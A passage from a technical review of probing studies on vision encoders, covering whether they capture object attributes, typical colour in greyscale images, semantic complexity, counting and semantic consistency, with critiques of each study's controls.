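SigLIP's tie with Gemma is harder to interpret. A language model needs text to process, so Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten sentences about each object, then tried several ways of extracting a vector from Gemma. The worst used only the object's name and the model's input layer and scored 18.8, while the best scored 49.8. The researchers did no such search for the vision encoders, whose scores come from a plain average over positions in the last layer. This method is known to disadvantage MAE in particular. Better extraction might put several of the vision encoders ahead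 of Gemma.

Oneata and colleagues also suggest that training on class labels makes an encoder worse at capturing such attributes, because Max ViT, which learned from labels, did worse than Swin-V2, which they describe as self-supervised. That description is probably wrong. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) reports a self-supervised stage only for its largest network, which has 3 billion parameters, and the study used a version with 197 million. The model card for a smaller version, Hugging Face's *Swin Transformer v2 (tiny-sized model)*, shows the network sorting photographs into 21,000 ImageNet classes, as a label-trained network would. If Swin-V2 did learn from labels, the fairest remaining comparison is between DINOv2 and the larger Max ViT, which are 1.2 points apart. DINOv2 was trained on ten times as many images, so the study provides little evidence about whether labels help or harm.

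### Which properties are easiest to predict

The attributes fall into ten types. Probes did best on taxonomic attributes such as "is a mammal", on ways of moving, and on taste, though there are only three taste attributes. The worst attribute for every model was "different sizes", which describes the range within a kind of object rather than any one example.

Vision encoders generally beat simple word vectors on visible properties, as expected. They also did better on function ("used for cutting") and encyclopaedic facts ("lives in deserts"), which should be easier to learn from text. The strongest language models came closer, and Gemma slightly outperformed every vision encoder on the Binder ratings.

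In the Binder ratings, the easiest attribute to predict was "angry" and the hardest for most models was "sound". This may have little to do with what the models encode, because few objects make people think of anger, so predicting a rating close to zero for every object would already give a small error. Oneata and colleagues also ran a version in which the probe predicts only whether a rating is above or below the median, which removes this advantage. In that version, SigLIP had a selectivity of 25.2 and Gemma had 25.7, while a perfect probe would get about 50.

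Models tended to score well on the same attributes. Across the McRae attributes, SigLIP's scores correlated at 0.94 with DINOv2's and at 0.93 with Gemma's, which Oneata and colleagues read as a degree of convergence between vision and language. But SigLIP's scores also correlated at 0.71 with those of an untrained copy of SigLIP. Much of this agreement must arise because some attributes are easy for almost any representation. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner and Lam, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what vision encoders share. Mahner and Lam broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions, and found that the dimensions common to many models depended more on conceptual properties than the dimensions specific to one model did.

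### Sweetness or food?

A probe learns from a list of objects that have an attribute and a list of those that don't. It can use anything that separates the two lists. Everything on the "tastes sweet" list is food, so a probe could classify many objects correctly by recognising food.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 objects are foods, and 50 of those foods are the only sweet objects. A probe that answers "yes" for every food finds all the sweet objects, so its recall is 100%, but only half its "yes" answers are right, so its precision is 50%. Its F1 is 67. Random guessing would get 5, so the probe's selectivity is 62, well above the average of any model in the study. Yet it can't distinguish sweet foods from other foods. The measured selectivities for "tastes sweet" were about 73 for CLIP and Swin-V2 and 72 for Gemma.

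Oneata and colleagues raise this problem and made a first attempt to measure it. For each attribute, they computed the share of its objects that belong to a single broad category, such as food or animals, and correlated this share with the probe's score. The correlation was 0.59 for CLIP, 0.56 for SigLIP, 0.55 for DINOv2 and 0.54 for Gemma. Attributes whose objects mostly belong to one category tend to be easier to predict, and for SigLIP this accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between attributes. Categories could still contribute to the remaining variation in less obvious ways.

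The paper prints predictions from four models, and all four wrongly classified kangaroos as having four legs, as most mammals do. Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder also classified tablecloths as having four legs, probably because photographs of tablecloths tend to include a table.

"Is dangerous" is a better test because its objects include dynamite, razors and bison, so no single category predicts the answer. Selectivity was lower, at 51.0 for Gemma, 44.8 for CLIP's image encoder and 38.7 for Swin-V2. One such attribute is too little evidence to conclude that models learn danger better from text than from pictures. A linear probe can still combine evidence for several categories, such as "weapon", "explosive" and "large animal", and then classify an unseen rifle correctly because it trained on pistols. Holding out all weapons at once would be a stricter test. Another would be to predict a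 property within one category, such as which foods are sweet.

### Reading a banana's colour from a grey picture

Ordinary photographs of bananas contain yellow pixels, so a colour probe that succeeds on them may be detecting only those pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether a probe can find an object's usual colour in a picture that contains no colour.

The researchers assembled 708 object classes, each with one usual colour from a set of ten and up to five photographs. The labels came from an earlier set of object-colour pairs and from Wikidata. Many of the single-coloured Wikidata entries were Pokémon characters, so the researchers capped these at 50. White was the most common colour, with 99 classes, so always answering "white" gives an accuracy of 13.98%.

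A photograph converted to grey still contains some information about colour. A common formula for the grey level of a pixel is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure yellow becomes 226, which is almost white, and pure blue becomes 29, which is almost black. A probe could therefore learn that light grey objects tend to be yellow. Chen and colleagues reduced this cue with histogram equalisation, which respaces the grey levels of each picture so that all are about equally common. A pixel brighter than 90% of its picture ends up near 230, whether the original picture was light or dark.

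Equalisation keeps the order of the grey levels, though, so a banana that was lighter than the table behind it remains lighter. To check whether this still revealed colours, the researchers used Visual-CounterFact, which pairs pictures of objects with recoloured copies, such as a blue strawberry, and turned both versions grey. A probe for the colour in the recoloured picture did barely better than always choosing the most common colour, while probes for the object's usual colour did clearly better on both the originals and the recoloured copies. The information left in the grey pictures therefore has more to do with the kind of object than with the colour of the particular one shown.

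The probes never trained on the test classes. To classify a grey banana, a probe had to use what it had learned from other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils. It averaged its predictions over all of a class's pictures to give one answer per class.

At their best layers, the five encoders scored between 40.2% (Swin-V2) and 43.8% (DINOv2), with CLIP, SigLIP and ViT-MAE in between. The confidence intervals extend three to seven points either side, so these scores don't establish a ranking. ViT-MAE did far worse than the other encoders in Oneata and colleagues' tests but about as well as the others here, perhaps because this study looked at every layer and ViT-MAE's accuracy falls towards the last. Training on captions gave CLIP and SigLIP no advantage, even though captions might mention that bananas are yellow.

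Larger versions of DINOv2 did better.

| DINOv2 version | Parameters | Colour pictures | Grey | Grey and equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Base | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Large | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Each step is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, but the order is the same in all three columns. Removing colour lowers scores by far more than the difference between the smallest and largest encoders, so a probe on ordinary photographs mostly detects visible colour.

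### Does the probe recognise the object first?

If the encoder links bananas to yellow, a probe should be able to read the colour at about the same layers as the object. Chen and colleagues trained a second probe to identify the object, out of all 708 classes, from the same grey pictures. Its training data had to include other pictures of each class, since a probe can't identify a class it wasn't trained on. The accuracy of the two probes rose and fell together across the layers of each encoder, most closely in CLIP and DINOv2. In some encoders, though, colour accuracy peaked earlier and declined while object accuracy kept improving.

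A rise with depth is weak evidence, because many kinds of information become easier to read in the middle and later layers. A more specific test compares the two probes' mistakes. Suppose the object probe mistakes a grey lime for a lemon. If the colour probe also relies on what the object looks like, it should tend to answer "yellow" instead of "green". In later layers of every encoder except ViT-MAE, the colour probe's answer matched the usual colour of the predicted object in about 55% to 65% of cases. It matched the correct colour less often, so the two probes seem to make related mistakes.

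The researchers conclude that the colour signal is tied to object identity but not fully determined by it. It is still unclear how closely the signal is tied to the particular object rather than its general type. The study has no baseline that predicts colour from a broad category, and none from an untrained encoder. If the training classes include lettuce and spinach, a probe can predict "green" for an unseen cabbage because the cabbage looks like a leafy vegetable. Holding out all vegetables from training would prevent this.

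### After training inside a vision-language model

Developers of vision-language models often continue to train the vision encoder together with the language model. Chen and colleagues compared three encoders before and after such training. They also probed the image's vectors inside the language model, averaged over all image positions. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent on grey, equalised pictures.

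| Encoder and model | Probe for | Original encoder | Encoder after training | Inside the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in Molmo | colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 |
| | object | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| CLIP in mPLUG-Owl | colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| | object | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| | object | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 |

In both CLIP-based models, training made the object much harder to read from the encoder and the colour somewhat harder. Later parts of the models recover most of this loss. In Molmo, colour returns to near its original level at the first layer of the language model, and object recognition recovers over later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery in object recognition happens in the module that connects the encoder to the language model.

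The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, and with blank images the probes did little better than always choosing the most common answer. So the encoder's vectors must have contained the information about the object, but in a form that a linear probe on their average could not extract. Averaging may partly explain this, since the connecting module in mPLUG-Owl collects information from the patches with learned attention, which can keep information that averaging loses.

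PaliGemma's encoder barely changed. Selectivity on the semantic norms is also nearly the same, as Oneata and colleagues measured 50.1 for SigLIP and 49.9 for PaliGemma's version of it. Three models are too few to tell whether the difference comes from SigLIP, the connecting module or how the developers trained each model. But researchers who get a low score from the encoder of a finished vision-language model should probe later in the model before concluding that it lacks the information.

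Colour was never easier to read inside the language model than in the original encoder, so these scores show no sign that the language model adds its own knowledge that, for example, bananas are yellow. When the models were asked for the typical colour of the objects in the grey pictures, Molmo was right for 44.5% of classes, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for only 4.1%, although a probe could read the colour from PaliGemma's vectors about as well as from Molmo's.

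### Ruling out the category

Both studies rule out memorisation by holding out whole kinds of object. Chen and colleagues also remove the property they test, colour, from the picture. This can't be done for most of the 278 attributes in the semantic norms. For example, no one can remove sweetness from a photograph of a plum and still show a plum. But the norms cover function, danger and taste, while the colour study covers only one property, which may not be typical. In both studies, a probe could still be identifying an object's broad category and giving the usual answer for that category.

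The same limit applies to *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), a similar study of seven models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. GPT-4.1 labelled 12 properties from the objects' names. For properties that come in degrees, such as mass, GPT-4.1 compared the objects in pairs, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into a ranking. A linear probe then used the difference between two unseen objects' vectors to predict which object ranked higher.

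On average, probes could read all 12 properties above chance from both the camera images and the words of the instruction. At the word that names the object, probes beat chance by 0.19 for mass and fragility, 0.30 for price and 0.31 for whether an object is associated with a sound. These four gaps are comparable because each test compares two objects and has a chance level of 0.5. The gap of 0.41 for the object's category comes from a test with several classes and a lower chance level, which leaves more room for improvement. The tests used only 40 objects from one collection and 15 from another, so small differences are unreliable. Still, these models seem to record price more clearly than mass, although mass matters more to a robot that has to lift the object.

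*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) removed the category shortcut altogether by simulating boxes whose mass and friction were unrelated to their size or colour. A puck struck each box at a known speed, and a linear readout of a frozen encoder's vectors had to predict how far the box would slide. The puck's speed alone explained 52% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. Adding footage of the box up to the moment of contact did not improve the prediction for any encoder. When the readout also received clips of two earlier strikes on the same box, it explained between 98% and nearly 100% of the variation, but only about 50% when the clips showed a different box.

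An encoder can therefore provide information about a hidden property when the pictures contain evidence of it, here movement. Without such evidence, it can only reflect what is typical of similar-looking objects, and no value was typical for these boxes. Any success at predicting a real object's mass from a single photograph must rest on such an association between appearance and mass.

The high scores did not depend on a good encoder, however. With a fixed camera and an empty table, a network with random weights scored 0.977 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.995 for V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video. The encoders' scores differed widely only when Mehta and Baviskar varied the camera, lighting and clutter from clip to clip. V-JEPA 2 then still scored 0.974, while DINOv2 fell to 0.673 and the random network fell to 0.476, no better than predictions from the puck's speed alone.

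## Testing for semantic complexity

A photograph of a street market shows many more kinds of things than a photograph of an egg on a plate. Basaj et al. and Oleszkiewicz et al. call this variety semantic complexity, and they tested whether encoders capture it. In their main test, Sentence Length, a probe predicts how many different visual words an image contains. The name comes from a language test in which a probe predicts roughly how many words a sentence has.

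The language test counts every word, including repeats. That wouldn't work for images, because SLIC cuts every image into about the same number of superpixels. The image version counts only distinct words, so it measures variety more than length.

### From a photograph to a bin

Suppose SLIC's three runs cut a photograph of a dog on a gravel path into 145 superpixels. Many of these belong to the same few words for gravel and fur, and all 145 together cover 24 of the 50 words in the extended study. The study sorts images by this count into six bins: under 18, 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–27, and 28 or more, so this photograph goes into the fourth. A logistic regression probe must then predict the bin from the encoder's representation of the whole photograph.

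The bins hold roughly equal numbers of images, so about half of all ImageNet photographs contain at least 23 of the 50 words. Most of these photographs have one main subject, and few people would list 23 different things in them, so the count must include a good deal of variation in surfaces and backgrounds.

The scores fell sharply between the two studies, but so much else changed that they can't be compared.

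| | 2021 study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 100 words from 55 classes | 50 words from all 1,000 classes |
| Sentence Length bins | 5, equally wide | 6, equally full |
| How AUCs are computed | each bin against all the others | each pair of bins |
| Sentence Length AUC | 0.838–0.877 | 0.769–0.775 |
| Character Bin AUC, size | 0.937–0.964 | – |
| Character Bin AUC, shape | – | 0.797–0.850 |
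| Character Bin AUC, colour | – | 0.872–0.893 |

The bins alone could account for a large difference. Suppose a probe can estimate the number of words in any image with a typical error of 4. It will almost never confuse an image with fewer than 13 words with one that has more than 42, the ranges Basaj and colleagues use in their printed examples of simple and complex images. But its AUC will be only about 0.67 when it has to separate images with 21 or 22 words from images with 23 to 25. Bins with equal numbers of images have most of their boundaries in the middle of the range, where many images differ by only a few words.

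The differences between encoders also nearly disappeared. In 2021 SwAV scored lowest, 0.039 behind SimCLR v2, but in the extended study all four encoders were within 0.006 of one another. Averages can hide differences, though, and Basaj and colleagues noticed that SwAV recognised simple images comparatively well despite its low overall score, while BYOL did worse on them.

A probe can rank images instead of sorting counts into bins. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) looks for a single direction in the embeddings along which images are ordered by an attribute such as age. Even untrained encoders produce partly ordered embeddings, so some of the Sentence Length score may also come from the network's design rather than its training.

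### Single superpixels

The Character Bin tests are named after a language test of predicting how many characters a word has. Here a superpixel corresponds to a word and its pixels to characters, so the encoder receives a picture of a single superpixel instead of the whole photograph.

In 2021, Basaj and colleagues had the probe predict which of six size bins a superpixel fell into. They measured size as the number of pixels outside the plain grey background. AUCs ranged from 0.937 for MoCo to 0.964 for SimCLR v2. The task is easy, since an encoder that recorded little more than the amount of grey could do well.

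The extended study replaced size with two other properties. The first is compactness,

CO(S) = A(S) / A(C),

where A(S) is the area of the superpixel and A(C) is the area of a circle with the same perimeter. If the perimeter is P, the circle's area is P²/4π, so the compactness is 4π·A(S)/P². A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 0.26. About half of the superpixels scored below 0.263. Few of them can have been such thin strips, so the low scores probably come from ragged outlines, which add to the perimeter.

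The second property is the average colour deviation, which the study calls intra-cluster variation. For a picture with red, green and blue channels it is

ICV(S) = (σ_red + σ_green + σ_blue) / 3,

where each σ is the standard deviation of one channel within the superpixel. A piece of clear sky scores close to zero. A superpixel with deviations of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 scores 0.08, which puts it in the second-lowest of six bins.

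SimCLR v2 had the highest AUC for shape, at 0.850, and MoCo had the lowest, at 0.797. BYOL had the highest AUC for colour, at 0.893, and the other three were between 0.872 and 0.879.

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that encoders capture semantic complexity, but they also say that Character Bin tests only surface information. The second description is more accurate, because a scrap of patterned wallpaper can have a more ragged outline and more varied colours than a face without having more meaning.

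### What people call complex

Neither study checked its counts of visual words against human judgements of image complexity, beyond printing sample images that look simpler or more complex. Several research groups have collected such judgements for other purposes. The largest collection, IC9600, has 9,600 images in eight categories, with each image rated by 17 people.

Shen, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity in Complexity*, tried to predict the ratings in four collections from just two counts. One program, SAM, divided each image into segments at several scales, so that a car, its wheel and its hubcap could all be segments. Another, FC-CLIP, found the objects that it could name. The researchers then fitted

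rated complexity ≈ a + b·√(segments) + c·√(named objects)

to part of each image set and tested it on the rest. On six sets of scenes and art, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which compares only their order, was between 0.73 and 0.89. The table shows how much each count contributed on four of these sets.

| Image set | Segments only | Named objects only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
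| IC9600 scenes | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| IC9600 paintings | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Savoias scenes | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Savoias Suprematist art | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.89 |

Suprematist paintings consist of geometric shapes, and FC-CLIP identified few objects in them. People still rated some as much more complex than others, and the number of segments predicted these ratings better than in any other set. People can evidently see complexity in a picture without recognisable objects. In the two IC9600 sets, naming objects also added little to predictions based on the number of segments.

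The formula did worse on two other sets, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.61. It overestimated the complexity of regular patterns, such as shelves of books or rows of windows, because it counted every book and window. The visual-word count may handle such patterns better, because similar superpixels from ten identical chairs would add only a few visual words, whereas FC-CLIP would count all ten chairs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a count of distinct things matches human ratings better.

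*Complexity in Complexity* (Sarıtaş, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) added two terms to the formula: a measure of how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, averaged over four resolutions, and a count of distinct colours. Together these raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.87 on computer-generated images of furnished rooms, and from 0.66 to 0.83 on abstract photographs. The researchers chose the precision of the colour count separately for each image set to get the best correlation, which slightly inflates the results.

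Two of the rooms show why counting segments and objects was not enough to predict complexity. One had 177 segments and 35 named objects, and the other had 185 and 38, so the original formula predicted almost the same complexity for both. But people rated the second room as much more complex. It had patterned bookshelves and a patterned blanket, and it scored 92 out of 100 for differences between neighbouring pixels, while the first room scored 20.

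The meaning of a picture also affected how complex people found it. Sarıtaş and colleagues assembled 100 surprising photographs, including one of sheep racing, and 100 more ordinary ones. Participants saw pairs of pictures and chose the more complex one, making 18,000 judgements. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated how surprising each picture was. Adding this rating to Shen and colleagues' formula raised its correlation with participants' judgements from 0.78 to 0.83. Some participants said they had judged pictures more complex because something in them was weird or confusing.

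Human ratings of complexity therefore combine the number of parts, the amount of pattern and colour, and how unusual the scene is. A probe that predicts the ratings well may be detecting any of these.

### Predicting the ratings from frozen encoders

In *DReX*, Skaza, Madinei and colleagues (2025) predicted complexity ratings from two frozen encoders, a small DINOv3 and a ResNet-50 trained on class labels. They trained a readout on 6,720 images from IC9600, and its predictions on the 2,880 test images had a Pearson correlation of 0.958 with the human ratings. The same readout reached 0.857 on Savoias and 0.784 on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection made for object detection.

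These results show that the frozen vectors contain most of what is needed to predict rated complexity, without any training on captions. For comparison, *Cross-Modal Scene Semantic Alignment for Image Complexity Assessment* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.57 between the IC9600 ratings and edge density, a traditional measure of clutter. The readout from the frozen vectors has several layers and about 1.8 million trainable weights, so its results don't show that rated complexity is linearly decodable.

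The correlation on IC9600 fell to 0.931 when Skaza and colleagues replaced DINOv3's vector with zeros, and to 0.839 when they did the same to ResNet-50's. The comparison was uneven, because ResNet-50 supplied 3,840 numbers from four depths of the network, while DINOv3 supplied 384 from its last layer. The researchers also didn't retrain the readout after removing an encoder, so the scores don't measure what each encoder could do alone. And removing ResNet-50's earliest features, which should be the closest to plain edges, made hardly any difference. The larger drop for ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that complexity is mostly a matter of texture, which convolutional networks are known for, or that DINOv3's more semantic representation adds little.

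A measure can match human complexity ratings well without measuring meaning. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) uses no trained readout. It estimates how many directions a network's features for one image spread over, and for a ResNet this number has a correlation of 0.72 with the IC9600 ratings. Yet the number can also rise when an image is corrupted and loses meaning. The paper attributes this to the network concentrating its activity in a few directions when it recognises an image confidently, and spreading it over many when the image is ambiguous.

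### From two to three

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether 46 encoders register the number of things in an image. Every encoder had a direction from "two" to "three" within each kind of image, but that direction carried over detectably to another kind in only 46.9% of tests. The change from "dog" to "horse" carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests.

The table gives the average alignment between a direction found in pictures of dots and the changes from two to three in other images. A value of 1 means they point exactly the same way, and a dash means the alignment was no better than for random pairs of images.

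| Encoder | Other dots | Computer-made spheres | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.50 | 0.05 | – |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.12 | – |
| MAE | 0.67 | 0.30 | – |
| CLIP | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Adding a dot or a sphere covers more of the background, so an encoder that recorded only the covered area could show some alignment between dots and spheres without representing number. This may be what happens in MAE, which learned only by filling in missing pixels and shows no alignment between dots and digits. Area is a poor explanation for the CLIP and SigLIP results in the last column, because a handwritten 3 doesn't cover 50% more paper than a 2. The two models' training captions could have linked dots and digits, since "three" describes both three dots and the digit, but an alignment of 0.17 is weak.

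As evidence about complexity, these results are encouraging but narrow. They suggest that some encoders trained on captions have a weak representation of "three" that applies to more than one kind of picture. They don't show whether encoders represent larger numbers, or how many different kinds of things a picture contains.

### Counting further

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* found that probes could count small numbers of pedestrians or traffic barrels in driving scenes fairly well when these were close, but less well when they were far away.

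*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou et al., 2026) tested counting with pictures of Go boards. The task was to count the black stones, and the number of white stones varied so that the total area covered by stones would not reveal the count. Each stone was the size of the image region covered by one of the encoder's output vectors. A linear probe classified each vector as representing a black stone or not, and the researchers added up the positive classifications. For Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, this total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, on boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's own answers were little better than guesses when there were more than eight black stones.

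The encoder clearly registers each stone. But the counting happens outside it, and a simple program could count the stones from the raw pixels by checking each position for a black disc. So the result doesn't show that the encoder represents "fifteen" anywhere.

*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by giving its probes only one vector per image, either the summary vector or the average over patches. The pictures contained between 1 and 100 objects. Linear probes could read the number from the averaged patches in early layers of the encoders, but from the summary vector only in later layers. However, the probes used pictures of dots of a fixed size, in which 100 dots cover 100 times the area of one, so they could have succeeded by measuring how much of the canvas was white.

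The same collection contains pictures that could have ruled this out, in which the objects shrink as their number grows so that the total area stays the same. Fu and colleagues used these only to test whole vision-language models. The four better models answered 79.1% correctly, slightly more than the 77.8% when the area grew with the number, so they don't seem to depend on total area. But when the total area is fixed, the size of each object gives away the number, because objects a tenth of the size are ten times as many. A probe should therefore be trained on one set of pictures and tested on the other, in both directions. If it learns to measure total area from the pictures where area grows, it will give much the same answer for every constant-area picture. Training on the constant-area pictures instead would expose a probe that measures object size, because it would fail on the other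 set.

### Separating meaning from clutter

Encoders certainly register visual clutter, and that may be all that Sentence Length detects. The number of visual words in a photograph rises with the variety of its surfaces, whether or not these belong to different things, and the probes' scores have no untrained baseline or simple measure of clutter for comparison. The high scores for Character Bin and human ratings don't establish whether encoders represent anything more abstract, since both depend heavily on outlines, colours and patterns. The best evidence that they do is the link between dots and digits in CLIP and SigLIP, but it concerns only the step from two to three.

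A decisive test would vary semantic complexity and visual clutter separately. For example, a researcher could photograph twelve objects on a table. In one set of pictures, all the objects are mugs of various colours, shapes and patterns. In the other, each is a different kind of household object. The objects are chosen so that the two sets match in the number of edges, colours and segments, and in the area the objects cover. Half the pictures in each set have a plain tablecloth and half have a busy one.

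The probe would first learn to predict the number of different kinds of objects in ordinary photographs, using human labels instead of GoogLeNet's clusters. If the encoder encodes meaningful variety in a linearly decodable form, the probe should predict a higher number for the mixed objects than for the mugs, and the tablecloth should make little difference. If the probe relies on clutter, its predictions should rise with the busy tablecloth and hardly differ between the mugs and the mixed objects.

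An easier check, which needs no new photographs, would be to predict the Sentence Length bins from edge density, the number of colours and the number of segments, and compare the AUC with the encoder's. If these three measures alone reached about 0.77, the published scores would give no reason to think that the encoders capture anything beyond clutter.

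## Testing for semantic consistency

If part of a giraffe replaces the toaster in an image of a kitchen, the scene no longer makes sense. Basaj et al. and Oleszkiewicz et al. tested whether encoders register such changes by adapting odd man out, a language test that swaps one word of a sentence for another. They call the visual version Semantic Odd Man Out (SOMO).

The researchers alter a photograph by replacing one superpixel with a similarly shaped one from another photograph. The new superpixel must belong to a different visual word, so brick might replace a patch of fur on a wolf's flank. A logistic regression probe must then classify photographs as altered or intact using only the encoder's representation. Half of the photographs are altered.

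### Opposite conclusions from the same test

In 2021 the researchers chose the superpixel at random. For the extended study they favoured superpixels near the middle of the image and made two variants. In the "far" variant, the new visual word rarely occurs in the same images as the word it replaces; in the "close" variant, it often does. The table gives the AUCs, and its last column is newly calculated.

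| Encoder | Random place (2021) | Central, far | Central, close | Far minus close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 0.559 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.020 |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.625 | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.021 |
| BYOL | 0.615 | 0.845 | 0.817 | 0.028 |
| SwAV | 0.530 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.017 |

Basaj and colleagues concluded from the first column that self-supervised encoders retain information about consistency poorly. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues concluded from the next two columns that the same four encoders do contain this information. They acknowledged the contradiction and argued that the central placement matches semantic inconsistency better.

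Besides the change in placement, the vocabulary shrank from 100 words to 50, and the new word was now chosen by how often it occurs together with the old one. In 2021 it only had to differ from the old word. The choice of new word can't account for much of the rise, because even the close scores are 0.20 to 0.31 higher than those of 2021.

Placement is the most likely cause. ImageNet photographs usually show their subject near the middle, so a central swap tends to replace part of it, while a random swap often lands on the background. But neither study tried both placements with the same vocabulary. Patch size could also matter, since superpixels from SLIC's coarsest run are about five times as large as those from its finest.

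### Inconsistent, or only altered?

An AUC of 0.85 means that the probe can usually distinguish an altered photograph from an intact one. But unlike a swapped word in a sentence, a patch can leave a seam or a jump in colour, brightness or sharpness, so the probe may be detecting these traces rather than the change in meaning.

The far scores, for patches that rarely occur with the original word, are only 0.017 to 0.028 higher than the close scores, for patches that often do. This difference is 5% to 8% of the amount by which the far scores exceed guessing (also calculated for this report). If the probes relied mainly on meaning, the difference should be much larger, so most of the signal may come from detecting an edit.

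The gap is only a rough guide to how much meaning contributes. It could be too small because close replacements can also be absurd. For example, wolves often stand on grass, but a patch of grass on a wolf's flank makes no sense. The gap could also be too large because words that rarely occur together probably name things that differ more in colour and texture. Rare words seldom occur with any other word, so the far variant may also use rarer words, and a probe could learn to recognise the things they name in any picture.

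The researchers' inspection of the images suggests that success depended on appearance. In 2021, SimCLR v2 did fairly well on changes that people notice easily and worse on patches that blended in without disturbing large areas of texture or colour. Basaj and colleagues found no sign that success depended on which word replaced the original. In the extended study, the probes still missed subtle changes that people could see.

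However, the low scores from 2021 are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a probe can detect any seam, because random swaps must also have left seams. A central patch may be easier to detect because it damages the main subject, which is mostly what these encoders learn to represent, whether or not the patch makes sense there.

The test lacks a control that swaps patches within the same visual word, such as one wolf's fur for another's. If the probe scored 0.82 on these swaps, 0.84 on close ones and 0.86 on far ones, nearly all of its success would come from detecting edits. If it scored 0.55 on same-word swaps instead, the change of word would matter a great deal.

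Even this control has a weakness, because one patch of fur usually matches another in colour and leaves a fainter seam when swapped in. A stricter version would compare swaps that change the colour but not the visual word, such as white fur for brown fur, with swaps that change the visual word but hardly the colour, such as brown bark for brown fur. The visual words would also have to be coherent, which is doubtful for such broad clusters.

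Neither study reports a score for an untrained network or for people, as Conneau and colleagues did for the language version.

### Do projection heads explain the differences?

SimCLR adds a small network, called a projection head, on top of the encoder during training and removes it afterwards. The training loss pushes the head's output to stay the same however an image is cropped or recoloured. The encoder's output, one step earlier, can keep more information about these changes. Basaj and colleagues suggested that this might help a probe detect alterations. They described SimCLR v2 and BYOL, which had the two highest scores in 2021, as trained with a projection head, and SwAV and MoCo v1 as trained without one.

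In the extended study, however, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues list SwAV as having a projection head. If that is right, the highest and lowest scores in 2021 both came from encoders with a head. The later scores don't fit the suggestion either, because MoCo v1 scores higher than BYOL in both the far and the close variant, and MoCo v1 has no head in either account. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues found no visible reason for BYOL's low score.

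The four encoders also differ in loss function, batch size (256 to 4,096 images) and training length (200 to 800 passes through the data). Isolating the head's effect would require training the same encoder with and without it.

### Captions that do not match

In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2021) altered captions instead of images. They probed three models, VSE++, VSE-C and HAL, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object.

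The researchers replaced the grammatically central word of a caption with another word of the same general category, for example changing "a boy with an umbrella" to "a bear with an umbrella". They used BERT, a language model, to select the most plausible of ten altered captions, then tested whether a probe could detect that a caption had been altered. In a separate test of complexity, a probe had to sort images into six ranges by number of objects. The table gives the linear probes' percentage accuracy across the three models.

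| Input to the probe | Altered caption | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| Image vector | 50.4–51.0 | 61.3–63.3 |
| Caption vector | 71.0–75.6 | 61.0–61.7 |
| Both vectors, end to end | 71.3–75.8 | 64.1–65.2 |

The image vector alone was bound to fail on the altered captions, since nobody can tell from a photograph alone whether its caption has been changed. Combining the image with the caption was a more informative test, but adding the image hardly helped. It changed the linear probes' accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.3 points, and the accuracy of probes with a hidden layer by at most 1.3 points. The probes seem to have relied on odd wording, since a linear probe on BERT's vectors reached 76.8% without the photograph.

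Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suggest that the image added noise to a task that language patterns could mostly solve. More fundamentally, the linear probes add a score for the caption to a score for the image, so they can learn to treat "bear" as a sign of a wrong caption, but not to do so only when the photograph shows a boy. A more direct test would measure the similarity between the caption and image vectors, which these models learned to make high for matching pairs.

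The authors also conclude that language mattered more than vision for estimating complexity, but their scores for the number of objects show the opposite. In all three models, the image vector did slightly better than the caption vector, though neither did much better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Objects in unusual company

More recent work has tested a related question on current encoders: whether an object is harder to recognise beside things it rarely appears with. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how typical a pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information,

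NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)),

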